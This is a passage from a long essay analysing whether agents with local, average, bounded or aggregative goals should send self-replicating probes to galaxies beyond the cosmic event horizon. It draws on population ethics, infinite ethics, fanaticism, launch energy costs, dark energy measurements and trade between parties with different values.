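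In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. An agent can either raise their welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, it is always better on the average view to help the existing people, because that raises the average to 2, while the average stays below 1.5 however many new people are created.

Now suppose the settlement would have a trillion people, and another 10 billion people live elsewhere with an average welfare of 0. Helping the people at home gives an overall average of 1, and founding the settlement gives about 1.48. The theorem includes a formula for how large the background population must be before the preference changes, and here about 3.4 billion people are enough.

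The result holds only if the total population is finite and the background's average welfare stays fixed as the background grows. The required size of the background depends on the options, and larger settlements generally require a larger background. If the additive view ranks two options equally, the theorem doesn't determine how the average view ranks them.

A similar theorem covers variable value views, on which extra people add value at a diminishing rate, but it gives no general figure for how large the background must be. Given a large enough background, many theories that count inequality as bad rank outcomes the same way as prioritarian views, provided that the background's whole distribution of welfare stays fixed.

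Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism is one theory that does not approach an additive view. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. It can imply that adding one excellent life makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it, simply because a great many slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas think this implication is crazy.

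Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. These background populations are very large relative to a decision about people alive today, but not relative to one about settling galaxies. Bostrom's conservative figure is that a single galaxy has room for 10²¹ people at a time. The average view would behave additively about the whole one-way region only if enormous populations existed beyond the event horizon. Tarsney and Thomas regard such populations as speculative, but they note that if civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of them should be out of reach.

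They also calculated how the background affects the importance of preventing a catastrophe that would stop future people from existing. In their example, 10 billion people are alive now with a welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 will follow if there is no catastrophe. The background has an average welfare of 0. Their results imply that to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, the present generation should be willing to give up the following share of its welfare:

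| Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% |

An additive view with a critical level of 0 also gives 2 per cent.

Even with a large background, an agent who holds the average view needs some idea of c to decide whether to settle. If the background consists mainly of small wild animals with short lives, c is probably close to zero. Almost any settlement with lives worth living would then be an improvement, and a vast number of barely worthwhile lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, which is the kind of conclusion the average view is partly meant to avoid. If the background consists mainly of advanced civilisations, c could be very high or very low. If c is higher than the settlers' welfare, filling the one-way region with happy people makes the outcome worse, and adding more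 of them makes it worse still.

### Bounded goals in a crowded universe

If an agent wants only for one flourishing civilisation to survive somewhere, and is certain that there is one beyond the event horizon, its goal is met whatever it does. It has no reason to found settlements. It also has no reason to keep its own civilisation alive, because its goal gives that civilisation no special weight.

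This requires complete certainty. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability e that a civilisation will survive elsewhere, and an independent probability p that its own efforts will succeed. Its expected utility is

e + (1 − e)p.

If the agent is 99 per cent sure about the other civilisation, the differences between its options are a hundredth of what they would otherwise be, but the same option is still best.

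With a higher threshold, what already exists elsewhere can change which option is best. Suppose the agent wants at least five flourishing galaxies and has to choose between two for certain and a 50 per cent chance of five. If there are none elsewhere, it should take the gamble, since two galaxies are not enough. If there are three elsewhere, it needs only two more and should take the certain option. If there are five elsewhere, the choice makes no difference.

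A goal that approaches its limit gradually need not have this problem. Suppose the agent's utility is

U = 1 − exp(−V/K),

where V is the total value in the universe and K determines how quickly utility approaches its upper limit of 1. When V equals K, utility is about 0.63. If the background value is B, and the agent can add either x or y, the difference in utility between the two options is

exp(−B/K) × [exp(−y/K) − exp(−x/K)].

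The background appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every pair of options, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks them, even when they are gambles. The agent doesn't need to know B to choose between them, provided that B doesn't depend on its choice. If B is 10K, the first factor is about 0.000045, so everything the agent does matters about 22,000 times less than it would with no background value. If the rest of the universe is so bad that B is −10K, everything the agent does matters about 22,000 times more.

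Most other bounded utility functions don't have this property. Suppose n flourishing galaxies have a utility of n/(n + 1), and the agent can choose between one more for certain and a 50 per cent chance of three more. If no flourishing galaxies exist elsewhere, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375. If nine already exist elsewhere, the certain option has a utility of about 0.909 and the gamble about 0.912, so the gamble is better.

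Even with the exponential function, the background matters if the agent has another goal that the background doesn't scale down. Suppose the agent's overall utility is U plus the value of a local goal, and a launch would reduce the local part by 0.001. With no background value, a settlement worth K adds 0.63 to U, so the agent should launch. If B is 10K, the same settlement adds less than 0.00003, so it shouldn't. If the universe already contains enough of what the agent wants, the agent behaves as if its goals were purely local, although it still gives every galaxy the same weight.

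### Adding to an infinite total

Wilkinson writes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that current physics suggests the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many experiences of both pleasure and displeasure. The total is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even if everything elsewhere were good, the total would stay infinite whether a galaxy of happy people were added or removed. A simple sum therefore gives an aggregative agent no reason either to launch a probe or to refrain. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this problem infinitarian paralysis, and it affects every other choice the agent makes too. An agent with a purely local goal avoids it as long as its home region contains a finite amount of value.

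Some bounded and average goals have a natural way to rank options even if the background is infinite. With the exponential function, an infinite positive background reduces every difference between options to zero. But the ranking is the same for every finite background, however large, so the agent could keep using it. Tarsney and Thomas similarly suggest that an agent with an average goal could use the additive view that the average view approaches, provided the agent affects only a finite population. It would still need a way to define the average welfare of infinitely many people.

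An aggregative agent can more simply compare the outcomes place by place and add up the differences, rather than total the value in each outcome first. If a launch creates a settlement worth G and uses resources that would have been worth C at home, the difference is G in one galaxy, −C at home and zero everywhere else. The sum is G − C, just as it would be in a finite universe. It doesn't depend on distance, so value in the one-way region counts in full.

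To compare outcomes this way, the agent must know which place in one outcome corresponds to which place in the other. Wilkinson points out that the outcomes differ only in the agent's causal future, so the agent can identify places in that future by how far they are from events that both outcomes share.

The repair also means giving up an attractive principle. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, argues that in infinite cases an additive theory can't always count an improvement in one place as an improvement overall and also treat every rearrangement of the same values as neutral. Imagine an endless row of galaxies that are alternately empty and flourishing:

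0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

If the agent settles the first one, the row becomes

1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Settling the galaxy makes one galaxy better and none worse. But the new row, like the old one, contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so it is a rearrangement of the old one. If rearranging makes no difference, the agent has achieved nothing by settling the galaxy, and would achieve nothing by settling a million more.

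### Expanding regions

Adding up the differences may not work if there are infinitely many, as there could be if a settlement lasts for ever. Wilkinson describes a method, adapted from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, that can handle many of these cases. The agent picks a starting point, adds up the value inside a region around it in space and time, and lets the region grow without limit. One outcome is better than another if its total stays higher once the region passes some size, whichever starting point the agent picks.

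Suppose one universe has a happy life at every point on an infinite grid at every time from now on, and another has a happy life at each point only once. Both totals are infinite, but if we count the lives within a finite region and expand that region, the first universe's count becomes larger, so it is better.

For a settlement that eventually dies out, this method gives the same answer as before. Once the region is large enough to contain all the effects of the launch, the difference between launching and not launching stays at G − C. A settlement 14 billion light years away enters the sum later than one 5 billion light years away, but counts just as much.

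The order in which the agent adds up value can matter when the effects go on for ever. Cain (1995), in *Infinite utility*, criticised adding up value in order of time, showing that one action can be ahead at every moment even though another is better for each individual.

Settlement could produce such a case. Suppose each settler has one hard year, worth −1 compared with staying at home, and then one good year, worth +2. Ten times as many settlers arrive each year as the year before. Every settler gains overall, but the hardship of the latest arrivals always outweighs all the good years so far, so the total stays negative. Growth like this has to stop eventually in a finite region, and the total becomes positive a year after the last settlers arrive.

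### The problem with moving planets

Relativity also poses a problem for expanding regions. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances, how much time passes between events, and which events happen at the same time. No experiment shows which of them is really at rest.

Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid where a happy civilisation will last for ever. If a spacecraft visits, its gravity will set the planet's star system drifting very slowly. The visit makes nobody's life better or worse, so the outcomes with and without it should be equally good. But if Erid drifts, later lives are farther from the starting point and enter the growing region later, so the drifting outcome counts as worse under this method. The people on the drifting planet could just as reasonably consider themselves at rest, and would then get the opposite answer.

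The agent could use its own speed to define distance, but then an outcome could become better just because the agent sped up. It could instead require observers at every speed to agree, but then the method couldn't compare the two outcomes for Erid.

Wilkinson solves the problem by measuring separation in a way that all observers agree on:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²,

where Δx, Δy and Δz are distances in space, Δt is the time between the events, and the units make the speed of light equal to 1. The minus sign creates a new difficulty. Two events that a ray of light could connect have a separation of zero, however far apart they are, so a region containing everything within a given separation of the starting point extends for ever along the paths of light rays. Such a region can contain infinite value.

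Wilkinson's solution is to choose a starting point in the agent's past. Only a finite part of each region then overlaps the agent's future light cone, the only place where the outcomes can differ. Under his rule, one outcome is better if its lead from some starting point is finite and positive for all regions above a certain size, and there is no starting point from which it is similarly behind. The two outcomes for Erid are therefore equally good. So are two outcomes that differ only in whether an endless series of good events spreads to the left or to the right, which means a founder has no reason to prefer one direction to the other. Wilkinson thinks a version of the rule will probably work in an expanding universe, but he hasn't proved it for every realistic case.

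A settlement that eventually dies out and has no other lasting effects doesn't need this solution, because it makes only finitely many differences and any observer's regions will contain all of them once the regions are large enough. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that when we can affect, or predict our effects on, only a finite part of an infinite universe, many of the available repairs let us reason as if that part were all there was. They think it is improbable but not impossible that our actions have infinite predictable effects, and they say those cases remain unsolved. In his own paper, Wilkinson suspects that almost every practical choice makes an infinite or undefined difference. The two claims are compatible if most of those effects are unpredictable.

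Some theories of choice, such as evidential decision theory, make the stakes infinite in another way. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, including things the action doesn't cause. *On infinite ethics* notes that if infinitely many people very like you face the same choice, your decision is strong evidence about what they will all do. A founder's choice to launch would then be evidence of infinitely many launches, with infinite gains and infinite costs. Comparing totals within expanding regions could still favour launching if G is greater than C and each settlement is a limited distance from its founder, because a large enough region would then contain about as many settlements as founders.

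### Discounting from a centre

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) surveys other ways to avoid paralysis. One is to use hyperreal numbers, in which adding 1 to an infinite number gives a larger infinite number, so a new settlement increases the total. Another is to compare the average value per unit of volume across the universe. That wouldn't help a founder, because one settlement doesn't change an average over an infinite volume. Counting only what the agent can affect would give the one-way region full weight, and the total would be finite as long as the value in the affectable region was finite.

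The agent could also give outcomes less weight the farther they are from some centre. If value is spread fairly evenly through an infinite universe, the weighted total stays finite only if the weights fall faster than the inverse cube of distance, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius.

Suppose the weight at a distance of r million light years is 1/(1 + r)⁴. If matter were spread evenly, about half of the total weight in the infinite universe would lie within 4 million light years of the centre. The whole one-way region for probes at nine-tenths of light speed would contain less than 0.02 per cent of the total. A galaxy 10 billion light years away with 10²¹ people in it would count for about as much as 100,000 people at home.

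Discounting from a centre therefore makes a universe-wide goal nearly local. The agent may still have some reason to found a settlement in the one-way region, but almost any use of those resources at home would be better. The discount would also give distant lives less weight even where counting them fully wouldn't make the total infinite, which is the kind of discount Parfit thought absurd.

Discounting for time has a similar effect. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that an exponential discount can avoid paralysis but greatly weakens the case for giving priority to the far future. Wilkinson adds that such a discount has its own problem with relativity, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about how far in the future an event is.

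The agent also has to choose a centre. As with a local goal, this could be a fixed place or wherever the agent is. If it is a fixed place such as the Milky Way, settlers who share the founder's goal should give their own lives almost no weight.

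## How much do small doubts about physics or values change the decision?

Olson's result of exactly zero assumes that the standard cosmology is correct and that the agent gives distant places no weight. When he described the result on LessWrong, another participant objected that nobody can be so sure. If any assumption is wrong, a settlement beyond the return-signal radius might matter to the home civilization. Launching probes also seems to take so few resources that an expected value slightly above zero could justify launching many.

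Olson agreed, replying that "exactly zero" follows from taking the scientific assumptions at face value and applying them to Bostrom's argument, and that a real machine might find other arguments for expansion. An agent therefore has to weigh the size of its doubts against the resources a launch would use.

### The price of a launch

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any job without supervision. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams is enough for a machine that can start a settlement. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in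 1980 on much more cautious assumptions.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and build it into a swarm of solar collectors, which power electromagnetic launchers. The probes then need fuel only for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful power and that half of this power ends up in the probes. Dust could destroy a probe in flight, so they send two to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest.

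| How the probe slows down | Launch mass | Launch speed | Galaxies targeted | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5 c | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8 c | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 0.99 c | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| Expansion of space alone | 1 kg | 0.99 c | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

(The galaxy totals are lower than those based on Ord's figures because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and let the probes coast.)

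With 500-tonne machines, the same plans would take 754 to 11,400 years of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. A probe's chance of getting through falls exponentially as dust gets denser. By their formula, it takes about 31 probes to get one to the farthest galaxies, but it would take about 700 trillion if there were ten times as much dangerous dust.

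Other estimates differ mainly because they assume different numbers of destinations and different probes. The plan described earlier, with a probe for each of 10 million clusters, needs about an hour and a half of sunlight. It has far fewer destinations than the antimatter plan but allows about 270 times as much energy per destination.

Sturdier probes need much more energy. Suppose each one weighs 50 tonnes, most of it shielding, and the founder sends hundreds to every galaxy because so much can go wrong over billions of years. A trillion such probes at nine-tenths of light speed would carry as much energy as the Sun gives off in about six months. With more probes and some losses, the programme might take roughly 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output for a few thousand years, or a few years of full output.

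### The break-even point

The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, and six hours is 1.4 parts in 10 trillion of that.

| Plan | Sunlight needed | Share of the Sun's remaining output |
|---|---|---|
| One probe per cluster | 1.5 hours | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Fusion probes | 6 hours | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Sturdy 50-tonne probes | about 3 years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 500-tonne machines, fusion rockets | 11,400 years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

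Suppose an agent's goal is linear, so that every hour of sunlight is worth the same to it, and call the value of all the Sun's remaining output "one Sun". At the six-hour price, the agent has reason to launch if

p × w × V > 1.4 × 10⁻¹³,

where V is what the settlements could produce, measured in Suns, w is the weight the agent gives to things that happen out there, and p is the chance that the plan works.

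For fusion probes, V is about 7.6 × 10¹⁹ if each of the 762 million galaxies has 100 billion stars and each star can provide about as much as the Sun. Even if the agent gives the plan only a one in a million chance of working, it should launch unless w is below about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

This changes the conclusion for some goals that looked nearly local. With the weight 1/(1 + r)⁴ from the discussion of infinite universes, a galaxy 10 billion light years away counts for only a hundred-thousandth of a Sun. That is still far more than the 10⁻²³ or so of a Sun that the antimatter plan uses per galaxy, so the galaxy is worth settling. But a steady discount of 1 per cent per million light years reduces the value of a whole galaxy 8 billion light years away to about 10⁻²⁴ of a Sun, which is less than the plan uses. So an agent that cares a little about distant places can still have reason to stay away,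 but only if its concern fades extremely fast with distance.

A machine whose goal gives distant places a weight of exactly zero has no such concern, however few resources the launch takes. Most people are less certain about what they value. Someone who thinks that only the Milky Way matters may still see a one in a thousand chance that they are wrong, and the calculation suggests that this is far more than enough to justify launching. But it also assumes that the person can measure both sets of values in the same units, and it is not clear how many Suns a distant galaxy is worth to somebody who doubts that it is worth anything. The alternative values could also focus on reducing suffering, in which case the doubt might count against launching.

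### Doubts about physics

For an agent with a purely local goal, w is zero and only a benefit to home can justify a launch. If there is a chance p that help worth G Suns could somehow come back from the one-way region, the agent breaks even when pG equals the resources the launch uses, measured in Suns. For a benefit of one Sun, a chance of one in 7 trillion is enough, and few physicists would claim to know the far future well enough to rule out a chance that small.

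But an agent with this kind of doubt can usually wait. On Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put only 0.02 per cent of the reachable volume out of reach. An agent that values distant settlements for their own sake would lose those galaxies, but one that hopes the horizon isn't there would lose little, because if it is right, they won't be permanently out of reach. It can study the expansion for a million years and launch only if the evidence suggests that the horizon isn't there. The exception is when a way around the horizon works only if a probe has already arrived, for example because the probe must carry out a device to keep a connection with home.

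The calculation also counts only energy. The agent has to design the probes and build the swarm, and six hours of power may be worth more early in a civilisation's growth than later. The dangers are probably more important. Self-copying machines could go wrong close to home, and a launcher that can throw tonnes of material at half the speed of light would make a formidable weapon. If a launch has a one in a trillion chance of destroying everything the Sun could have provided, the expected loss is seven times the energy used.

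Doubts about physics add to the dangers as well as the benefits. If resources can come back from the one-way region, so can settlers whose aims have changed. The LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone who found a way around the speed of light would be a serious threat to everyone else. If q is the chance of such harm and H is its size, a local agent should launch only if

pG − qH > 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

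The term on the right is so small that the decision depends almost entirely on whether pG is greater than qH, and the agent may have no good way to estimate either product.

### Is dark energy constant?

Astronomers can test at least one of the assumptions behind the horizon. They describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density (unrelated to the weight above). If w is −1, the density stays constant as space expands. Dark energy thins out if w is higher and gets denser if w is lower.

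The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart, as measured today. Astronomers use this spacing as a ruler to measure how fast space expanded at different times. In March 2025 the DESI team published results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, DESI's measurements alone were compatible with constant dark energy. When the team added the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, the data favoured changing dark energy at 3.1σ. Adding exploding stars called type Ia supernovae gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue.

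If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, before claiming a discovery.

The 4.2σ result used supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile. Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025) recalibrated them in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, and *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) gives 3.2σ with the new calibration. It also gives 3.2σ and 3.4σ with updated versions of the two other main catalogues. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) argues that the case for changing dark energy is stronger now that the catalogues agree, though the drop in the strongest result could also be read as weakening it.

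The preferred values are rather odd because they imply that dark energy grew denser before it began to thin out. With the recalibrated supernovae, w is about −0.8 today but was below −1 until roughly 4 billion years ago. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas for how w might change and found the same pattern at 2.1σ to 3.7σ significance.

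Antipov's *Тёмная энергия теряет хватку?* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey's final analysis found a 2.3σ preference for changing dark energy when combined with DESI data, and about 3σ when the microwave background was added. Leaving out one dataset at a time moved the result between 2.3σ and 3.2σ. Earlier that year, the same survey had found no preference for dark energy's equation of state, w, to differ from −1. AstroArts' *ダークエネルギーサーベイで6年分のデータ解析完了* (2026) gives w as −0.981, with an error of about 0.02. The two results are compatible because the earlier fit assumed a constant w, and a w that starts below −1 and ends above it can average out close to −1.

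Critics of the evidence for changing dark energy question the data or the statistics. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee compared supernova distances with DESI's and found a mismatch that varies with epoch. According to takoekino.pro's *Космологи усомнились в признаках меняющейся темной энергии*, the evidence weakened considerably once they allowed for it. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, describes the conflict with the standard model as only a "mild parameter mismatch" and stresses the need to calibrate the supernovae accurately. Bayesian methods penalise a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, and the title of a paper by Lozano Torres, cited in *Sensitivity of calibration-free DESI DR2 BAO--supernova constraints to a distance-duality tilt* (2026), describes a 3σ preference "without decisive Bayesian evidence".

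Experts still disagree sharply. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" by the DESI result, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. According to Centrum.cz, DESI's full five-year analysis, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, is expected in 2027.

This dispute hardly affects whether a linear agent's doubts are large enough to consider. A 5 per cent chance that dark energy is changing and an 80 per cent chance are both billions of times higher than the break-even chance for a benefit of one Sun. But a change in dark energy helps home only if it moves the horizon far enough in the right direction.

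### Which changes would move the horizon?

The integral for the horizon distance, ∫ c dt / a(t), is finite only if the scale of space, a(t), keeps growing fast enough. If dark energy has a constant w above −1 and eventually dominates, a(t) grows in proportion to time raised to the power 2/(3(1 + w)). The integral is finite when this power is greater than 1, which means w is below −1/3. This is also the condition for the expansion to keep accelerating.

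The following figures keep today's expansion rate and amount of dark energy the same and change only w:

| Future value of w | Horizon distance (billion light years) | Return-signal radius at 0.9 c (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 12.7 | 6.0 |
| −1 | 16.6 | 7.9 |
| −0.8 | 24 | 11 |
| −0.6 | 42 | 20 |
| −1/3 or higher | no limit | no limit |

If w stayed at its preferred present value of about −0.8, the affectable universe would have about three times the volume it has in the standard model. But for probes travelling at nine-tenths of light speed, 85 per cent of the settled volume would still be one-way. The one-way region would start farther out, so an agent with a local goal could use more galaxies, but it would still have no reason to go beyond a certain distance.

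The one-way region disappears only if the acceleration ends for good. That would happen if the usual formula for a changing w, with the preferred values, held for ever. Dark energy would thin out so quickly that ordinary and dark matter would dominate again once space had stretched nearly fivefold. A signal from any galaxy could then reach home eventually, though expansion would weaken it. However, cosmologists use the formula as a convenient description of past measurements, and we can't infer from it what dark energy will do in the future.

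If dark energy fades, the expansion might reverse, though Schilling calls this remote. The galaxies would then come back together, but the collapse would eventually destroy both home and the settlements, so any help from the settlements would have to reach home before then. If dark energy grew stronger instead, the horizon would be closer and some galaxies that now seem worth settling would be out of range.

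### Tiny chances of enormous returns

Even if new measurements settled the question of dark energy, other loopholes would remain, such as faster-than-light travel or control over the expansion of space. The LessWrong commenter worried that an agent might spend everything it has on settlements if there is any chance at all that one of them will find a way to unlimited resources. Olson replied that this is a general problem in decision-making, and said he had once written a screenplay about an AI that devotes cosmic resources to religion in the hope of gaining something infinite.

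Small doubts can change the decision for only some agents. Suppose an agent has one Sun's worth of energy at home and could gamble all of it on a chance p of getting 10²⁰ times as much. If its goal is linear in energy, it should gamble whenever p is above 10⁻²⁰. With a larger prize, an even smaller chance would be enough.

Now suppose the agent's goal is bounded, with U = 1 − exp(−E/K), where E is the energy at home and K is the energy of one Sun. Keeping the one Sun it has gives a utility of 0.63. Utility can't exceed 1, so the agent should risk everything on a chance p of unlimited energy only if p is above 0.63. It may still risk a small amount. Spending a small fraction c of a Sun lowers its utility by about 0.37c, while a chance p of unlimited energy adds at most 0.37p, so it should launch only if p is greater than c. If a launch uses six hours of the Sun's output, c is one in 7 trillion.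 An agent with a bounded goal can therefore still act on small doubts, but the bound limits how much energy it should spend on them.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2022) argues that tiny chances of vast returns can be worth following. Wilkinson calls a view fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the certain benefit. In his main example, a donor can either pay for mosquito nets that will save a life or fund research with a minuscule chance of letting blissful minds run on an exotic form of matter in the very distant future. Wilkinson finds choosing the research uncomfortable, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

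*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), shows why gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous values are hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but it has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

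Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. Reckless theories imply that you should accept the final ticket. Timid theories imply that you should refuse one of the trades, even though it offers an enormously better prize for a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories imply that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first, which violates the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

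Bounded goals make an agent timid. With 20 Suns instead of one, the agent in the example would refuse to exchange them for a trillion if there were even a one in 100 million chance of ending up with nothing. This might be sensible for a government that wants to keep its people supplied, but it seems much less sensible if each extra Sun would support billions of people whose lives matter as much as anyone's.

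Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on what happens in places they can't affect. Universe-wide goals with a limit often have this problem, as the flourishing-galaxies example showed. The exponential function avoids it, but only because it has no lower limit, so a tiny chance of an enormous harm can still dominate the agent's decisions. A bounded local goal does better because the agent only has to know how much energy it has at home, which it can find out, and that amount can't fall below zero.

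If an agent instead rounds very small probabilities down to zero, its decision depends on how it groups the possibilities. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than one in a trillion, and can think of 1,000 independent loopholes in physics, each with a one in 10 trillion chance of being real. It ignores every loophole if it considers them one at a time, but the chance that at least one is real is about one in 10 billion, well above its cut-off.

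Even a reckless agent need not spend its energy on distant settlements, because other long shots compete for it. If the agent hopes that somebody will discover a way around the horizon, it could build laboratories in the Milky Way or in settlements inside the return-signal radius, which could report a discovery home by ordinary signals. Settlements in the one-way region would be worse places for this research, because they could report a discovery only if it made a message home possible.

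## What happens when agents with different goals share the universe?

If an agent with purely local goals lives on the same planet as one with aggregative goals, the two make unusually good trading partners. The local agent has no use for the one-way region, and the aggregative agent has no special attachment to home.

### Dividing the galaxies before launch

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could all get a future they consider nearly ideal, gives an example of such a trade. Most people might be content with a much better version of ordinary life, while a minority accepts total utilitarianism. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get almost everything they want.

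Suppose probes travel at nine-tenths of light speed, so that settlements in about 2 billion galaxies could signal home and settlements in about 12 billion could not. A local party, with 90 per cent of the votes, wants as much energy as possible in the Milky Way. An aggregative party, with the other 10 per cent, wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. They could divide everything by votes, or they could trade:

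| | Milky Way | Galaxies that can signal home | One-way galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local party, by votes | 90% | 1.8 billion | 10.8 billion |
| Aggregative party, by votes | 10% | 0.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Local party, after trading | 100% | 2 billion | none |
| Aggregative party, after trading | none | none | 12 billion |

The aggregative party's share grows from 1.4 billion galaxies to 12 billion. The local party gets the rest of the Milky Way and the rest of the galaxies that could send it energy, and gives up only claims that were worthless to it.

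Many other deals would also leave both parties better off. The local party would lose nothing by giving away its one-way galaxies, and the aggregative party would gain from any deal that left it with more than 1.4 billion galaxies. Forethought notes that the outcome of bargaining depends on each side's power and on what would happen without an agreement. Launching takes so little energy that the aggregative party might be able to go ahead alone. In that case, the local party's main offer would be a promise not to interfere.

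If galaxies were sold on an open market, and all 20 billion reachable ones were together worth as much as the world's total assets (roughly $500 trillion in early 2026), each would cost $25,000. The price would probably be lower, since many people would place almost no value on a distant galaxy, and buyers who wanted to exchange messages with their settlement would pay less for one in the one-way region. But if somebody bought every galaxy at $250 each, or 1 per cent of the world's assets in total, a government a thousand years later might well call the sale unfair and cancel it.

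Differences in patience and caution, as well as in location, can give people reasons to trade. People who want benefits soon could sell distant galaxies to people who don't mind waiting. If aliens might already have settled some galaxies, cautious people could sell those to people willing to take the chance.

An agent with a satiable goal is especially easy to accommodate. The agent in the earlier example that stopped after 29 backup settlements would need only 29 of the 12 billion one-way galaxies. Forethought recommends giving a small share of resources to satiable moral views, because nobody can be sure which moral view is right and a small share could almost fully satisfy these.

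Two parties with unlimited aggregative goals have less to offer each other, because both want every galaxy. They might still gain by sharing galaxies instead of dividing them. Suppose one wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, and a galaxy whose society is both blissful and wise gives each party a fraction h of what it would get from a galaxy devoted entirely to its own goal. If they split 12 billion galaxies equally, each gets 6 billion. If they share them all, each gets the equivalent of 12h billion, which is better when h is more than 0.5 and comes to 9.6 billion when h is 0.8. Forethought doubts that h would usually be so high, since the best way to produce one kind of value is probably very specific and poor at producing another.

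Trades may also become harder with time, because extremely rich people have satisfied most of their ordinary wants, and what they still want may have no limit. Some might collect galaxies for their own sake. A party that would happily give up the one-way region today might refuse once it had everything it wanted at home.

### What can prevent a trade?

The transfer of the aggregative party's share of the Milky Way is the easier part of the deal to enforce, because it could happen in instalments as that party's probes leave. Neither side would then have to trust the other much.

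Promises about what the settlers will do are much harder to enforce. If the aggregative party promises that its settlements won't contain slavery, those at home can't detect or punish a breach in the one-way region. Forethought thinks that superintelligent machines might make unbreakable contracts possible. For these settlements, the contract would have to be built into the probe, which both parties would have to inspect before launch. Even then, the settlers' aims might drift.

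No army from the one-way region can reach home, so distance removes the common objection that trade may make a rival dangerous. The local party would only need to worry about probes that stopped on the way out and turned back.

Threats are a more serious problem, because others have more ways to threaten an agent that cares about every galaxy. Suppose the local party says it will send probes to fill distant galaxies with suffering unless the aggregative party surrenders more of what it owns at home. Carrying out the threat would use little energy and harm nothing the local party cares about. The aggregative party can't make the same threat in return, because it would have to threaten something at home, where the local party can watch and defend itself.

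Even rare threats could do enormous damage. If 1 per cent of settled galaxies were used to carry out threats, and each did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one did good, the harm would slightly outweigh all the good in the other 99 per cent. Threats that nobody carries out could still transfer resources from scrupulous people to unscrupulous ones. Forethought considers the problem important but has not studied it in depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

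Some people would object to the trade because of what the buyers plan to do. Someone who wants distant galaxies left untouched, or who fears that settlements will contain terrible suffering, has a stake in the one-way region and may refuse to give up a claim to it. If such people are a majority, they could ban settlement altogether. If they object only to one kind of settlement, the two sides could compromise. For example, if ruling out any form of suffering reduced the value of each settlement by 5 per cent, the aggregative party might gladly accept that condition in return for permission to launch. The objectors would then need the same sort of contract built into the probe.

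### Who will end up in distant galaxies?

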